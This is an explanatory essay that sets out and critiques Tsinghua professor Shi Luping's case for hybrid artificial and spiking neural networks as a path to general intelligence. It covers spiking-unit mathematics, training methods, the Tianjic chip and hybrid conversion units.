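# Shi Luping's case for combining artificial and spiking neural networks to reach general intelligence

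## Shi Luping and the two kinds of neural network

Shi Luping, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that researchers should combine two kinds of neural network to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a human can. Units in the artificial neural networks (ANNs) of computer science pass on continuous numbers, while those in the spiking neural networks (SNNs) of neuroscience send brief all-or-nothing pulses.

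Shi's team states the claim with some care. *A framework for the general design and computation of hybrid neural networks* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which Shi co-authored, says only that many people regard the combination as "a promising direction". Shi's research centre, CBICR, uses the boldest wording in *Heterogeneous Fusion Neuromorphic Computing System*, where it describes either kind of network alone as "insufficient to support the exploration of artificial general intelligence" and the hybrid as "one of the most promising approaches". This wording allows for other routes but leaves very little room for ANNs on their own.

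### Shi, the centre and the company

Shi came to the subject from materials science and data storage. He studied physics and crystal materials at Shandong University and earned a doctorate from the University of Cologne in 1992. After postdoctoral posts in Germany and Hong Kong, he spent almost seventeen years at the Data Storage Institute in Singapore, where he directed laboratories for optical media, non-volatile memory and "artificial cognitive memory". He moved to Tsinghua University in March 2013, according to its staff profile *Shi Luping*. That background may help explain why so much of his case for AGI concerns hardware.

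In September 2014 Tsinghua opened the Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research (CBICR), with Shi as its director. Seven parts of the university are involved: the departments of precision instruments, computer science, electronics, microelectronics, automation and materials, and the medical school. Shi named them at a press conference in October 2020, as reported in Guangming Daily's *一场科技成果发布会背后的三点启示* (2020). He also said that the real difficulty was the way universities divide up their disciplines, rather than the science or technology. Hardly anyone has the right training for this research as a result, he said, so staff from all seven parts met for half a day every week.

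Shi's team has a commercial interest in hybrid hardware, and it also produced most of the published evidence for the hybrid approach. CBICR states in *Research and development of the first heterogeneous fusion neuromorphic computer* that its results gave rise to a company, Beijing Lingxi Technology (Lynxi). Lynxi was founded in 2018 and sells brain-inspired chips, computing boards and servers, according to the business directory Craft's *Lynxi*. The company is listed among the affiliations on the 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues. It later developed a vision chip with Shi's team that won a prize in November 2024, according to Tsinghua University's *2024 World Internet Conference Leading Science and Technology Award* (2026). Shi also chairs an industry alliance for brain-inspired intelligence, according to a speaker's biography, University of Shanghai for Science and Technology's *Luping Shi*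 (2026).

### Two traditions

Brain-inspired computing, or neuromorphic computing, is the design of chips, software and models on principles taken from the brain. *Advancing brain-inspired computing with hybrid neural networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a review that Shi co-authored, traces the field to the late 1980s, when engineers built analogue circuits that imitated neurons, the retina and the cochlea, hoping to match the brain's very low power consumption. Around 2000, spiking networks and methods for training them developed quickly, though people mostly used them to simulate brains. In the 2010s people began using them for practical tasks such as classifying images and recognising speech. The fourth and latest stage is the team's own chip, Tianjic, which runs both kinds of network. Because the history ends with the team's own product, it warrants a little caution, but the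 earlier stages explain why SNNs and ANNs grew up in separate communities with different hardware and aims.

Shi makes the same distinction when he talks about AGI. *China's brain-inspired computing team explores uncharted AI territory* (Wang and Zhao, 2021), a feature for the Xinhua news agency built around an interview with Shi, describes two mainstream approaches. Computer scientists run ANNs on conventional computers, which keep memory and processor apart and move data between them. Brain scientists try to reproduce the behaviour of neurons and the connections between them (synapses), using spiking networks and chips that combine memory and processing.

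### One unit of each kind

A unit in an ANN receives numbers from the units in the layer before it. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function:

a = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the incoming numbers, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and a is the number the unit passes on. A common choice for f returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The function has to be nonlinear because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without f a hundred layers could do no more than one. The equation has no term for time.

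In an SNN it does. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which Wu, Deng and colleagues (2017), in *Spatio-Temporal Backpropagation for Training High-performance Spiking Neural Networks*, write as:

τ · du/dt = −u(t) + I(t)

The membrane potential, u, is named after the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. In the model, it is a running total of recent input. I(t) is the input at time t, a weighted sum of the pulses, called spikes, that arrive from other units. The term −u(t) is a leak that drains the potential faster when it is higher, so without input u decays exponentially towards zero. A larger time constant τ makes this decay slower. When u passes a threshold, the unit sends out a spike and u drops to a reset value. Every spike is the same size, so a unit can convey information only through when and how often it fires.

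Computers solve this equation in discrete steps. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, leaving out a small constant term, the potential at each step is the new input plus a fixed fraction of the previous potential. If the unit has just fired, the potential is the new input alone.

Suppose the unit keeps a fraction of 0.8, the threshold is 1, and an input of 0.5 arrives at every step. After the first step the potential is 0.5. After the second it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is still too low. After the third it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.22, so the unit fires and starts again from nothing. It will fire at steps 3, 6, 9 and so on. An ANN unit with the same input, and with the simple f described above, returns 0.5 at the first step and has no need of a second. Other constant inputs give other rhythms:

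| Input at every step | ANN unit returns | Spiking unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | never |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | every fifth step |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | every fourth step |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | every third step |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | every second step |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | every step |

At 0.2 the leak balances the input, and the potential approaches 1 without reaching it. The right-hand column also shows a drawback of using pulses, which is lost precision. Any input between about 0.41 and 0.55 makes this unit fire at every third step. Running the unit for longer does not distinguish these inputs, because the reset discards whatever lay above the threshold (0.22 in the example). A network can recover the lost precision by spreading a value over many units, but a single ANN unit can represent the value precisely on its own.

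In return, the spiking unit is sensitive to timing. If it receives two inputs of 0.6 in consecutive steps, its potential reaches 0.48 + 0.6 = 1.08 and it fires. If one empty step separates the same two inputs, the potential reaches only 0.984 and the unit does not fire. The plain ANN unit returns 0.6 twice in both cases.

### Memory

Every spiking unit has a built-in memory, which is the potential left over from earlier steps. This memory is short. If a unit keeps a fraction of 0.8 of its potential at each step, about a tenth of an input remains after ten steps, and a spike erases whatever is left.

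A plain ANN unit keeps nothing from one input to the next. To give an ANN memory, designers add loops that feed earlier outputs back to the units as part of their new input, which makes it a recurrent network. Wu and colleagues based their step-by-step equations partly on ideas from a well-known recurrent ANN, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has one gate to control how much of the past to keep and another to control what to output. In the spiking unit, the leak corresponds to the first gate and the threshold to the second. The two traditions are therefore closer than their names suggest, since a spiking network written out in steps is a recurrent network whose units can output only 0 or 1.

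Liu and colleagues describe the usual division of labour, in which ANNs are strong at "deterministic, static, specific tasks in noise-free environments" and SNNs at dynamic tasks in noisy surroundings. This describes an ANN with no loops or other way of handling sequences fairly, but it fits much less well with the ANNs that people have used for years to transcribe speech in noisy rooms.

### Training

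ANNs owe much of their success to gradient descent. A training program measures the error in the network's output, works out how a slight change in each weight would change the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation carries this calculation from the last layer back to the first, and it needs a usable slope at every unit.

A threshold has no usable slope. If the input in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the unit still fires at every third step, so the calculated slope is zero and provides no basis for adjusting anything. Exactly at the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and the slope is infinite.

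Researchers had found several ways of avoiding the problem before Shi's team took it up. Some used local rules borrowed from biology, in which a connection grows stronger or weaker according to the relative timing of the pulses at its two ends. Wu and colleagues thought high performance was hard to reach this way because each connection adjusts without regard to the whole network's output. Others trained an ordinary ANN and then converted it into an SNN of the same shape, with each spiking unit's firing rate representing the number the ANN unit would have passed on. This works, but the spiking network does none of the learning. A few groups applied backpropagation directly to spiking networks, but only from layer to layer, ignoring how each potential depends on the previous time step.

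Wu, Shi and their co-authors posted their own method, spatio-temporal backpropagation, in 2017 and published it in a journal the following year. The method lays the network out as a series of copies, one per time step, so that the error travels back through both the layers and time. It also replaces the unusable slope at the threshold with a usable one. They tried four curves for this substitute slope. The simplest is a rectangle, which gives the slope a fixed positive value when the potential is within a certain distance of the threshold and zero everywhere else. A narrower rectangle is also taller, and closer to the true slope. The units still fire all or nothing while the network runs, and the program uses the substitute only to compute how to change the weights.

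In the example, if the rectangle extends 0.3 to either side of the threshold, the potentials 0.9 and 1.22 fall inside it and the first, 0.5, falls outside. The first step still gets part of the correction, because 0.8 of its potential carried over to the second step and the same fraction of the error signal passes back the same way.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and on a version of MNIST for spiking networks. They also tested it on pedestrian detection, using their own small dataset of 1,509 training images and 631 test images. They reported the best accuracy of any training method for spiking networks at the time. The tasks were easy even by the standards of 2017, and they compared the method only with other SNNs, so the result showed that SNNs could learn by gradient descent but not that they could match ANNs. Spiking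 models have since become much larger. In September 2025 a different group, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presented a large-scale model called SpikingBrain-1.0, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils brain-inspired AI for next-gen efficient computing* (2025).

The method was also useful for Shi's project because, when both kinds of network can be trained by gradient descent, a single error signal can adjust them together. The team later trained the spiking parts of its hybrid networks this way.

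### Why pulses can save energy

An ANN unit with a thousand inputs performs a thousand multiplications each time it runs. In a spiking network each input is either 1 or 0, so a unit needs no multiplication and only adds the weights of the connections where a pulse has just arrived. Multiplication takes more energy than addition in digital circuits, and connections without a pulse require no computation. If few units fire at any moment, most of the network is idle. Chips for spiking networks often keep each unit's weights next to the circuit that uses them, which also reduces the energy used to move data.

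Zhao and colleagues counted the operations that ANN and SNN versions of an object-tracking program performed on Tianjic chips. The ANN needed 3,580 million multiplications and the SNN 44.5 million. The ANN needed 3,600 million additions and the SNN 377 million, although the SNN also needed 355 million simple logical operations that the ANN did not. The difference in measured energy was much smaller than the eighty-fold difference in multiplications.

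All of this depends on pulses being rare and on a chip that can skip the silent connections. The graphics processors that run most AI work best when multiplying large, full tables of numbers, and they ordinarily multiply the zeros along with everything else. A spiking network also has to run for several time steps where a plain ANN runs once (the unit in the example needed three steps to produce its first pulse), so on a graphics processor it can easily need more computation than the ANN.

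## The argument, premise by premise

Shi and his colleagues have spread their case across papers, interviews and press statements. They argue that today's AI is narrow, that ANNs and SNNs are good at different things, and that the brain, the one clear example of general intelligence, consists of very different parts working together. Nobody understands the brain well enough to copy it, they say, so researchers should combine what they do know about it with computer science. They see the main obstacles as the two fields' different training and different machines. Some of these premises are much better supported than others.

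### Existing AI is narrow

At the press conference in October 2020, Shi described earlier AI successes, such as AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players, as "narrowed" AI. These systems matched or beat people in one area but could not transfer the ability to another task. He defined AGI as AI that should be able to do every task humans can do, and Guangming Daily quotes him as adding that this means "brain-like". If "brain-like" describes how the system works, the addition is a problem, because brain-inspired computing would then be the route to AGI by definition. The rest of his argument depends only on the first part of the definition, which leaves open how to build AGI.

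In 2022 Zhao and colleagues wrote that they expect AGI to do well where five conditions are missing: sufficient data, clearly defined problems, complete knowledge, static states and a single system. The game of Go meets all five. A program can generate data by playing itself, the rules define winning, both players see the whole board, the board doesn't change while a player thinks, and the game is self-contained. A robot caring for someone at home would have few of these conditions, if any. Shi had made a similar point to Wang and Zhao the year before, saying that narrow AI struggles with "uncertain and dynamic complex problems without sufficient data".

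This was a fair criticism of AlphaGo, but it fits the large deep-learning models of 2026 much less well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported on the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, which are mostly software tasks. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof that month of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose assistant that also writes code and answers everyday questions, so it is hard to call Claude a solution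 for a single scenario. The leading companies keep many details of their models secret, but none has said that its models use spikes.

Shi's premise still partly holds. Software and mathematics meet several of the five conditions, since their problems are usually well defined and don't change while the model works. The recent results are therefore better evidence that AI can move between tasks than that it can cope with a messy and changing world. *Toward the Co-evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Brain Science* (2026), the summary of a Chinese research forum, still lists energy use, causal reasoning, generalising across tasks and continual learning as weaknesses of current AI. "Uneven" probably describes current AI better than "narrow" does.

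Shi's team has also adjusted its argument. In their 2024 review, Liu and colleagues credit current large models with "general intelligence" and present hybrids as a way to extend them. (Shi is a co-author, but Tsinghua University lists his colleague Rong Zhao as the corresponding author.) Designers could join several pretrained networks of different kinds, which might take less computing, storage and data than training one enormous network from scratch. This is a sensible reply, but it changes the argument considerably, because large ANNs are now part of the route to AGI and the question is whether spiking parts would improve them. Liu and colleagues concede that existing hybrids are fairly small and that there is too little data to train large ones, so the answer is still unknown.

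### Complementary strengths

The claim that ANNs and SNNs complement each other carries most of the weight. Liu and colleagues support it with a table that compares both with the brain. In condensed form:

| | ANNs | SNNs | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Static: a sum and a nonlinear function | Changes over time; can have several compartments | Complex cells with varied chemistry |
| Connections | Mostly forward and dense | Forward, sideways and backward; sparse | The same directions, even sparser; they grow and disappear |
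| Layout | Regular layers | Similar, plus layouts taken from the brain | Modules, hierarchies and loops |
| Signals | Mainly firing rates | Rates, timing and group activity | Many schemes at many scales |
| Learning | Mainly gradient descent across the whole network | Gradient descent and local rules | Many mechanisms at many scales |
| Source of computing power | Space | Space and time | Space and time |
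| Power use | High | Low | Very low |
| Timing | Synchronised | Synchronised or not | Synchronised or not |
| Best at | Deterministic, static, specific tasks without noise | Dynamic, sequential tasks with noise | Dynamic tasks in a noisy, open world |

This table is an odd argument for hybrids, because in almost every row the SNN entry either includes the ANN entry or is closer to the brain's. For example, spiking networks can learn by local rules as well as gradient descent, and can signal by timing as well as rate. Only the last row lists something that ANNs have and SNNs lack. A reader who trusted the table would probably decide to work only on SNNs. The review gives its reasons for keeping ANNs elsewhere. They compute densely and precisely, they can approximate a very wide range of functions, and research on them is well ahead of research on SNNs.

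Several of the ANN entries also don't account for recurrent networks and transformers. Transformers, the ANNs behind today's large language models, relate each word to the words before it, so they handle sequences without spikes. Processing language, which is full of ambiguity and mistakes, is far from a static, noise-free task.

Lei Deng, a co-first author of the team's 2019 paper on the Tianjic chip, gave a reason for the entry on noise in *Combined Intelligence* (2019), a magazine article from the University of California, Santa Barbara. An input too weak to reach the threshold leaks away, like the constant 0.2 in the earlier example, so the unit does not fire. This filters out weak noise when the signal is strong, but it also removes a faint, steady signal. An ANN can also learn to filter out weak inputs by subtracting a constant from the weighted sum before applying the nonlinear function.

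The same article describes the computer-science approach as a fast search through a database, which cannot "learn as it goes". The database comparison is wrong about ANNs, because training stores what a network has learned in its weights, and the network then runs without the training data. The claim about learning is closer to a real weakness, since training an ANN on new tasks tends to overwrite what it learned from old ones. *Brain-inspired global-local learning incorporated with neuromorphic computing* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which Shi co-authored, addresses this by combining gradient-style learning with local rules from neuroscience. It reports better results with heavy noise, with little data and on tasks learned one after another. This is some evidence that the two traditions complement each other, but it concerns learning rules, and according to the review's own table, an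 SNN can use both kinds of rule without an ANN.

Zhao and colleagues' example of video tracking is more convincing. An ANN that follows a moving object recalculates everything for each frame, even if hardly anything has changed. An SNN can process only the changes, but it has trouble expressing the exact position of a box around the object in pulses. This is a reason to combine the two in a tracker that must be fast and exact. But Zhao and colleagues say only that expressing the position is difficult for SNNs "at present", and a programmer could write an ANN that skips the unchanged parts of a picture.

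Even if ANNs and SNNs have complementary strengths, it doesn't follow that both are necessary. A lorry and a bicycle have complementary strengths, but most deliveries need only one of them. Liu and colleagues note that processing in time and processing in space "can often be interchanged", so an ANN can often do with more units what an SNN does with more steps. They think SNNs still have an advantage because they can reuse intermediate results from one step to the next, which may reduce the total computation. That advantage concerns efficiency rather than necessity, and recurrent ANNs reuse intermediate results too.

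The hybrid also faces competition from SNNs alone. Guoqi Li of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who co-wrote the 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues, now works on large models built from SNNs. In *Brain Inspired Large Models with Spiking Neural Networks*, he says that SNNs have come close to the performance of mainstream deep learning in general use and could lead future AI. If he is right, AGI may not need ANNs.

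### The brain as a model

Liu and colleagues start from the fact that the human brain combines advanced general intelligence with very low power consumption. Shi takes this as a reason to think that machines can do the same. "Silicon and carbon are very similar in terms of their elemental properties," he told Wang and Zhao in 2021, so if carbon can support general intelligence, silicon probably can as well. Whether it can depends on whether a silicon machine can process information in the right way, and has little to do with the chemistry of the two elements, which share a column of the periodic table. The argument would also support any other route to AGI on silicon chips, including ANNs on their own.

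The brain's variety gives more specific support to hybrids. Liu and colleagues describe evolution as a long process of hybridisation, in which the neocortex, which handles higher functions, developed on top of older regions that served survival and still work today. Neurons also vary widely. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has argued that their firing rates, the length and width of their fibres and many other properties follow skewed distributions, with many small values and a few very large ones. About 20% of neurons form a core network called a "rich club", and the other 80% form a periphery. According to the review, this arrangement balances accuracy against speed, and stability against the ability to change. Brain rhythms of different frequencies also interact, for example when a person pays attention.

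None of this is a division between ANNs and SNNs, because neurons in both the core and the periphery send spikes. Some cells in the retina pass on graded voltages, which are more like the numbers in an ANN, but they are a small minority. *脑科学与类脑人工智能* ("Brain science and brain-inspired AI"), the abstract of a talk on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website, lists five lessons that AI could take from the brain: more types of neuron, selective feedback and sideways links, wiring that changes with activity, ways to consolidate and erase memories, and modular organisation. It calls SNNs a "natural framework" for all five. On this view, an engineer who wants the brain's variety should build more varied spiking networks.

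Variety does not require spikes either. In a "mixture of experts", a common design in deep learning, several ANNs specialise and share the work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hybrids resemble this design, but answer that few people have explored mixtures of ANNs and SNNs. That is a good reason to study hybrids, but it is not evidence that they work better.

Their best reply is that ANNs and SNNs can describe the brain at different levels. Brain scans and scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of very many neurons, and researchers already use ANNs to model these averages. But the averages leave out exactly when each neuron fires, which an SNN can represent. A hybrid can therefore model slow, averaged activity with its ANN and precise spike timing with its SNN. Liu and colleagues describe a model in which an ANN directs attention and an SNN picks out spikes that coincide. As the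 two exchange signals, units that represent the same object come to fire together, while units for different objects fire at different times. This is one possible solution to the binding problem, which is how the brain keeps track of which features belong to which object.

This reply works well for neuroscience because it explains how an ANN can represent part of a brain in which nearly every neuron spikes. However, it makes the two networks a coarse and a fine description of the same kind of tissue. A large enough SNN could in principle produce the averages by itself, so the ANN's role is to save computation. The reply also leaves open whether general intelligence needs the fine description, and the success of large ANNs suggests that much of it does not.

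### Why join the two now

Deng gave the clearest version of the next step in 2019. He said that too many details of the brain are still unclear, so the computer-science approach "is very successful now, but the NS [neuroscience] model will be the future". To get further "at this stage", he argued, researchers should build a computing model that combines the two approaches. Deng seems to see the hybrid as a temporary measure, useful until people understand the brain. CBICR similarly describes its own work as ten years of developing brain-inspired computing "without a complete understanding of the human brain".

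Because the brain is poorly understood, it is also hard to know which of its features to borrow. Spikes may be essential to intelligence, or they may just be a good way for living cells to send signals along long, leaky fibres. In a talk translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, calls brain science "a kind of 'dark forest'" whose principles people are only gradually discovering. But he says that since 2018 people have found a feasible route to general AI, which is to train models on data and let intelligence emerge. He compares this to evolution, which produced life through a process that scientists still do not clearly understand. If Huang is right, people can build AGI before they understand the brain, and they don't need a hybrid network to do it.

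Shi believes that the time is right for a different approach. He told Wang and Zhao that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had set out to achieve general AI, and that the hardware of their day forced them to settle for one solution per problem. In 2020 he gave four reasons why this has changed, and he repeated them in 2021:

- Precision instruments reveal more and more about the brain, and science may be on the verge of understanding it.
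- Supercomputers can simulate brain-like systems, which saves money, effort and time.
- Big data and cloud computing have created a digital system about as complex as the brain, so that researchers can study the two side by side.
- Nanotechnology can produce electronic neurons and synapses that use about as little energy as real ones.

The point about instruments fits Deng's argument if scientists know enough to borrow from the brain but too little to copy it. That is plausible, though rather convenient. Supercomputers, big data and cloud computing have helped deep learning at least as much as brain-inspired computing, since companies use them to train large models. Only the nanotechnology favours spiking hardware, and the team's own chip did not depend on it. According to Tsinghua University's *Research survey*, the second-generation Tianjic uses a 28-nanometre process, which was already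 standard in the chip industry.

### People and machines

Pei, Deng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* that ANNs and SNNs represent information so differently that they run on "distinct and incompatible platforms", which is "retarding the development of AGI". Shi's team built Tianjic to remove this obstacle.

Incompatible hardware made it hard to run both networks efficiently, but it hindered research less. People can simulate spiking networks on ordinary computers, and Liu and colleagues mention two software packages, SpykeTorch and SpikingJelly, that add spiking units to PyTorch, a standard program for building ANNs. They also report that several leading brain-inspired chips now support both kinds of network. The largest advances since 2019 have come from ANNs, whereas one would expect them to have come from hybrids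 if incompatible machines had been the main thing delaying AGI.

Shi puts collaboration between researchers ahead of hardware. At the 2020 press conference, he complained of a shortage of suitably trained people and explained why the two fields are hard to join. Brain scientists explore the natural world while computer scientists care more about applications, and the two groups have different cultures, languages and goals. He said his centre had spent seven years only on "fusion, fusion and more fusion", and admitted that such collaboration is hard to sustain because each group has its own short-term and long-term interests. This premise has held up best, since the 2026 forum summary also found serious barriers between people who study the brain, people who design algorithms and people who build computers. However, the premise supports collaboration between the fields, which could just as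 well lead to better ANNs as to hybrid networks.

### How the claim has changed

AGI was not always given as the reason for this work. Peking University's notice of a talk by Shi in March 2018 does not mention it. The notice presents brain-inspired computing as a low-power technology that can learn, process unstructured information in real time and avoid the von Neumann design, which separates memory from the processor. A year later AGI was in the title of the team's paper in Nature, and Tsinghua University's *Professor Luping Shi's team published a cover paper in Nature* called the integration of the two approaches "one of the most promising solutions towards AGI". The 2022 paper used the weaker phrase "a promising direction", and the 2024 review says that hybrids have "the potential to facilitate" AGI. These differences are small, and the statements have different authors, so they do not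 show that Shi has lost confidence.

Shi's emphasis has shifted from AGI towards general-purpose computers. *The development of general-purpose brain-inspired computing* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), on which he was corresponding author, has an abstract about efficient computers that doesn't mention AGI. "General" now describes a computer that can run many kinds of program, which is a much easier goal than a machine that can do everything a person can. The same phrase is in the title of a three-page conference paper from March 2025, *Dual Driven Approaches for General-Purpose Brain Inspired Computing*, which Shi wrote with Yuqing Cong and Weihao Zhang. His group has also worked on more conventional AI, since Tsinghua University's publication list marks him as corresponding author of a January 2025 paper on an educational chatbot.

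Shi still lists AGI as a goal in his research survey, which runs to 2025, alongside vision chips and hardware for robots and self-driving cars. In an August 2026 biography, the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology credits him with proposing the hybrid architecture and lists its uses in brain simulation, medicine and smart cities, but does not mention AGI.

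## What the hybrid consists of

The word "hybrid" has three meanings in the work of Shi's team: a chip that can run both ANNs and SNNs, a system in which separate networks of both kinds work together, and a single model that mixes the two. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. A chip can run both kinds of network well even if there is never a good reason to mix them, and researchers can build a mixed model without a special chip. Wang, Ma and colleagues noted in *End-to-End Implementation of Various Hybrid Neural Networks* (2021), a paper from Shi's group, that people mainly studied hybrid models on ordinary processors and graphics processors at the time.

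### One chip for both kinds of network

Tianjic consists of many identical cores. Each core has five parts, four of which take their names from parts of a nerve cell. *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* describes how a signal passes through them, in this order:

| Part | In ANN mode | In SNN mode |
|---|---|---|
| Axon (input) | Holds incoming numbers | Holds the spikes of recent time steps |
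| Synapse (weights) | Stores the weights | The same |
| Dendrite (arithmetic) | Multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products | The same, but skips the multiplication if it covers only one time step |
| Soma (output) | Looks up the result of the nonlinear function in a table | Applies the leak, compares the potential with the threshold, fires and resets |
| Router (delivery) | Sends a packet with an address and an 8-bit number | Sends a packet with an address, whose arrival is the spike |

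Artificial and spiking neurons differ mainly in the soma. Both first need a weighted sum of their inputs, so the same circuits can compute it for both. Because of this sharing, a core that supports both kinds of neuron takes up only about 3% more area than a core that supports one.

Programmers can set a core's axon and soma independently to spiking or ANN mode. A core with a spiking axon and an ANN soma takes in spikes and sends out numbers, and a core with the opposite settings does the reverse, so either can act as a converter without extra circuits. The first Tianjic, from 2015, had only six cores, and all the parts of a core worked in the same mode, according to Qu, Ji and colleagues in *Research on General-Purpose Brain-Inspired Computing Systems* (2024). Independent settings came with the second generation, which Tsinghua University dates to 2017. The settings stay fixed while a program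 runs, so someone has to decide in advance which parts of a task will use spikes.

The second-generation chip has 156 cores. Each core has 256 units with up to 256 inputs each, which makes about 40,000 units ("neurons") and 10 million connections ("synapses") in total. The chip measures 3.8 by 3.8 millimetres, according to Synced's *Chinese Team's 'Tianjic Chip' Bridges Machine Learning and Neuroscience*. Many connections share a weight, because each core has only about 22 kilobytes of memory, too little for 65,536 connections at one byte each. Tianjic is tiny next to the large models the team now hopes to extend, which have billions of weights, although the team has put 25 chips on one board and planned to connect hundreds.

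An engineer could also put an ANN chip and an SNN chip side by side. Deng gave UCSB three reasons against this: the ratio of ANN to SNN chips would be hard to match to different workloads, the extra circuits for converting signals between chips would make the system less efficient, and programmers would have to manage chips that use different languages. These are good reasons to avoid separate chips if someone already wants both kinds of network, but they aren't reasons to combine the networks in the first place.

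### Similar chips elsewhere

Qu and colleagues describe two other brain-inspired chips that support both kinds of network in different ways. Intel's Loihi 2 lets a spike carry a whole number, while the first Loihi allowed only a plain pulse. SpiNNaker 2, whose developers include the University of Manchester, adds circuits for deep learning to conventional processor cores.

BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, is partly analogue, and its neurons are circuits whose real voltages rise and fall. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, explain that users can switch off the leak and the threshold, so that a neuron only adds up charge. Spikes can also have different strengths. These features let the chip do the multiplications and additions of an ANN.

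CBICR claims that Intel, IBM, the University of Manchester, Peking University and others have adopted its architecture. The Tsinghua papers make a weaker claim. Liu and colleagues write of "similar design philosophies" and Qu and colleagues of "similar hybrid architectures". The similarity is real, but it doesn't show that anyone copied Tianjic, because anyone who builds an SNN chip has an obvious reason to support the more popular kind of network too. Pehle and colleagues include Tianjic in a list of brain-inspired platforms but trace some of their design goals to limitations they found in earlier designs. CBICR also cites praise from Professor Furber, the head of SpiNNaker, but he was commenting on Tianjic's ability to run deep networks and did not say that his team had adopted its design.

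### Separate networks working together

The team's self-driving bicycle ran several cooperating networks on one Tianjic chip. One ANN detected people and obstacles in the camera image, and another kept the bicycle balanced. A third network, which imitates groups of neurons but uses numbers instead of spikes, tracked the person the bicycle was following. One SNN recognised voice commands. A second SNN switched the other networks on and off and moved the bicycle between five states, such as following a person and avoiding an obstacle. When this SNN signalled a turn, a converting core looked up a series of lean angles and sent them as numbers to the balancing network.

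The team trained the networks before loading them onto the chip, and each had its own job. The design would make just as much sense if an ANN handled the voice commands. If a system like this works well, that is evidence for dividing a hard task among specialised networks and for running them on Tianjic, but much weaker evidence that some of the networks should use spikes.

### Converting between spikes and numbers

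A model that mixes the two kinds of network needs a way to turn spikes into numbers and numbers into spikes. Zhao and colleagues call their converter a hybrid unit and write it as:

Y = Q·F·H·W(X)

X is the signal that goes in and Y is the signal that comes out. The letters stand for four operations, which the unit applies from right to left:

- W is the window, which cuts out a stretch of the input, such as ten time steps. This is how the unit reconciles the different time scales of the two networks.
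- H is the kernel, which gives each moment in the window a weight and adds up the weighted input.
- F is a nonlinear function, which can reshape the result.
- Q is the discretization, which puts the result into the form that the receiving network uses. It can read off one number per window for an ANN, or compare the value with a threshold to make spikes for an SNN.

Suppose a spiking unit fires three times in a window of ten steps. A counting kernel gives every step a weight of 0.1, so the hybrid unit returns 0.3 if F leaves the value unchanged. The timing of the three spikes makes no difference. Ten steps allow 1,024 spike patterns, which the counting kernel reduces to eleven values.

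A decaying kernel gives recent spikes more weight. In the right-hand column below, each step counts for 0.8 times as much as the step after it, and the ten weights again add up to 1:

| Spikes at steps | Counting kernel | Decaying kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The ANN now receives different numbers for early and late spikes. But a single spike at step 10 also gives 0.22, so the ANN can't distinguish it from three spikes in the middle of the window.

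Tianjic's axon can weight spikes in either way. Wang and colleagues also describe a conversion that keeps all the timing by giving the ANN each of the ten steps as a separate input. The ANN then needs ten times as many inputs, and the chip needs more cores. To turn 0.3 back into spikes, Tianjic can compare it with a new random number at every step and fire whenever the random number is lower. This produces an average of three spikes in ten steps, but it produces exactly three only about 27% of the time.

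Engineers who know how the two signals correspond can choose the kernel and the nonlinear function by hand. Otherwise they can train the hybrid unit, either separately or together with the networks on one or both sides of it. A trained hybrid unit is very similar to an ANN unit. It also takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function, but its inputs arrive at different times. Zhao and colleagues also allow a neural network to do part of the unit's work. A fair comparison should therefore give a plain ANN or SNN extra trained parts too, or the hybrid may perform better simply because it has more of them.

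### Ways of joining the networks

A hybrid unit can affect the receiving network through transmission or modulation. In transmission, its output becomes input to that network's units. In modulation, its output changes their settings, such as weights or thresholds. Liu and colleagues compare transmission to joining water pipes and modulation to turning a valve. The spiking unit in the earlier example fires every third step when its input is 0.5. If an ANN adds 0.1 to that input through transmission, the unit fires every second step. If the ANN instead raises the unit's threshold from 1 to 3, the unit stops firing, because an input of 0.5 can't push its potential above 2.5. Zhao and colleagues use thresholds this way to select which units of an SNN take part in each task. Modulation doesn't require a hybrid, though, since the gates of an LSTM do something similar within a single ANN.

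Designers also decide how closely to mix the networks. With weak coupling, they keep an ANN and an SNN whole and put hybrid units between them, so that each network can use the methods of its own field. Zhao and colleagues chose weak coupling because they expected joining complex networks neuron to neuron to be inefficient and unmanageable. With tight coupling, designers mix the two kinds inside small circuits or single units, for example by building the changing potential of a spiking neuron into a recurrent ANN. This allows new kinds of unit but requires much more frequent conversion.

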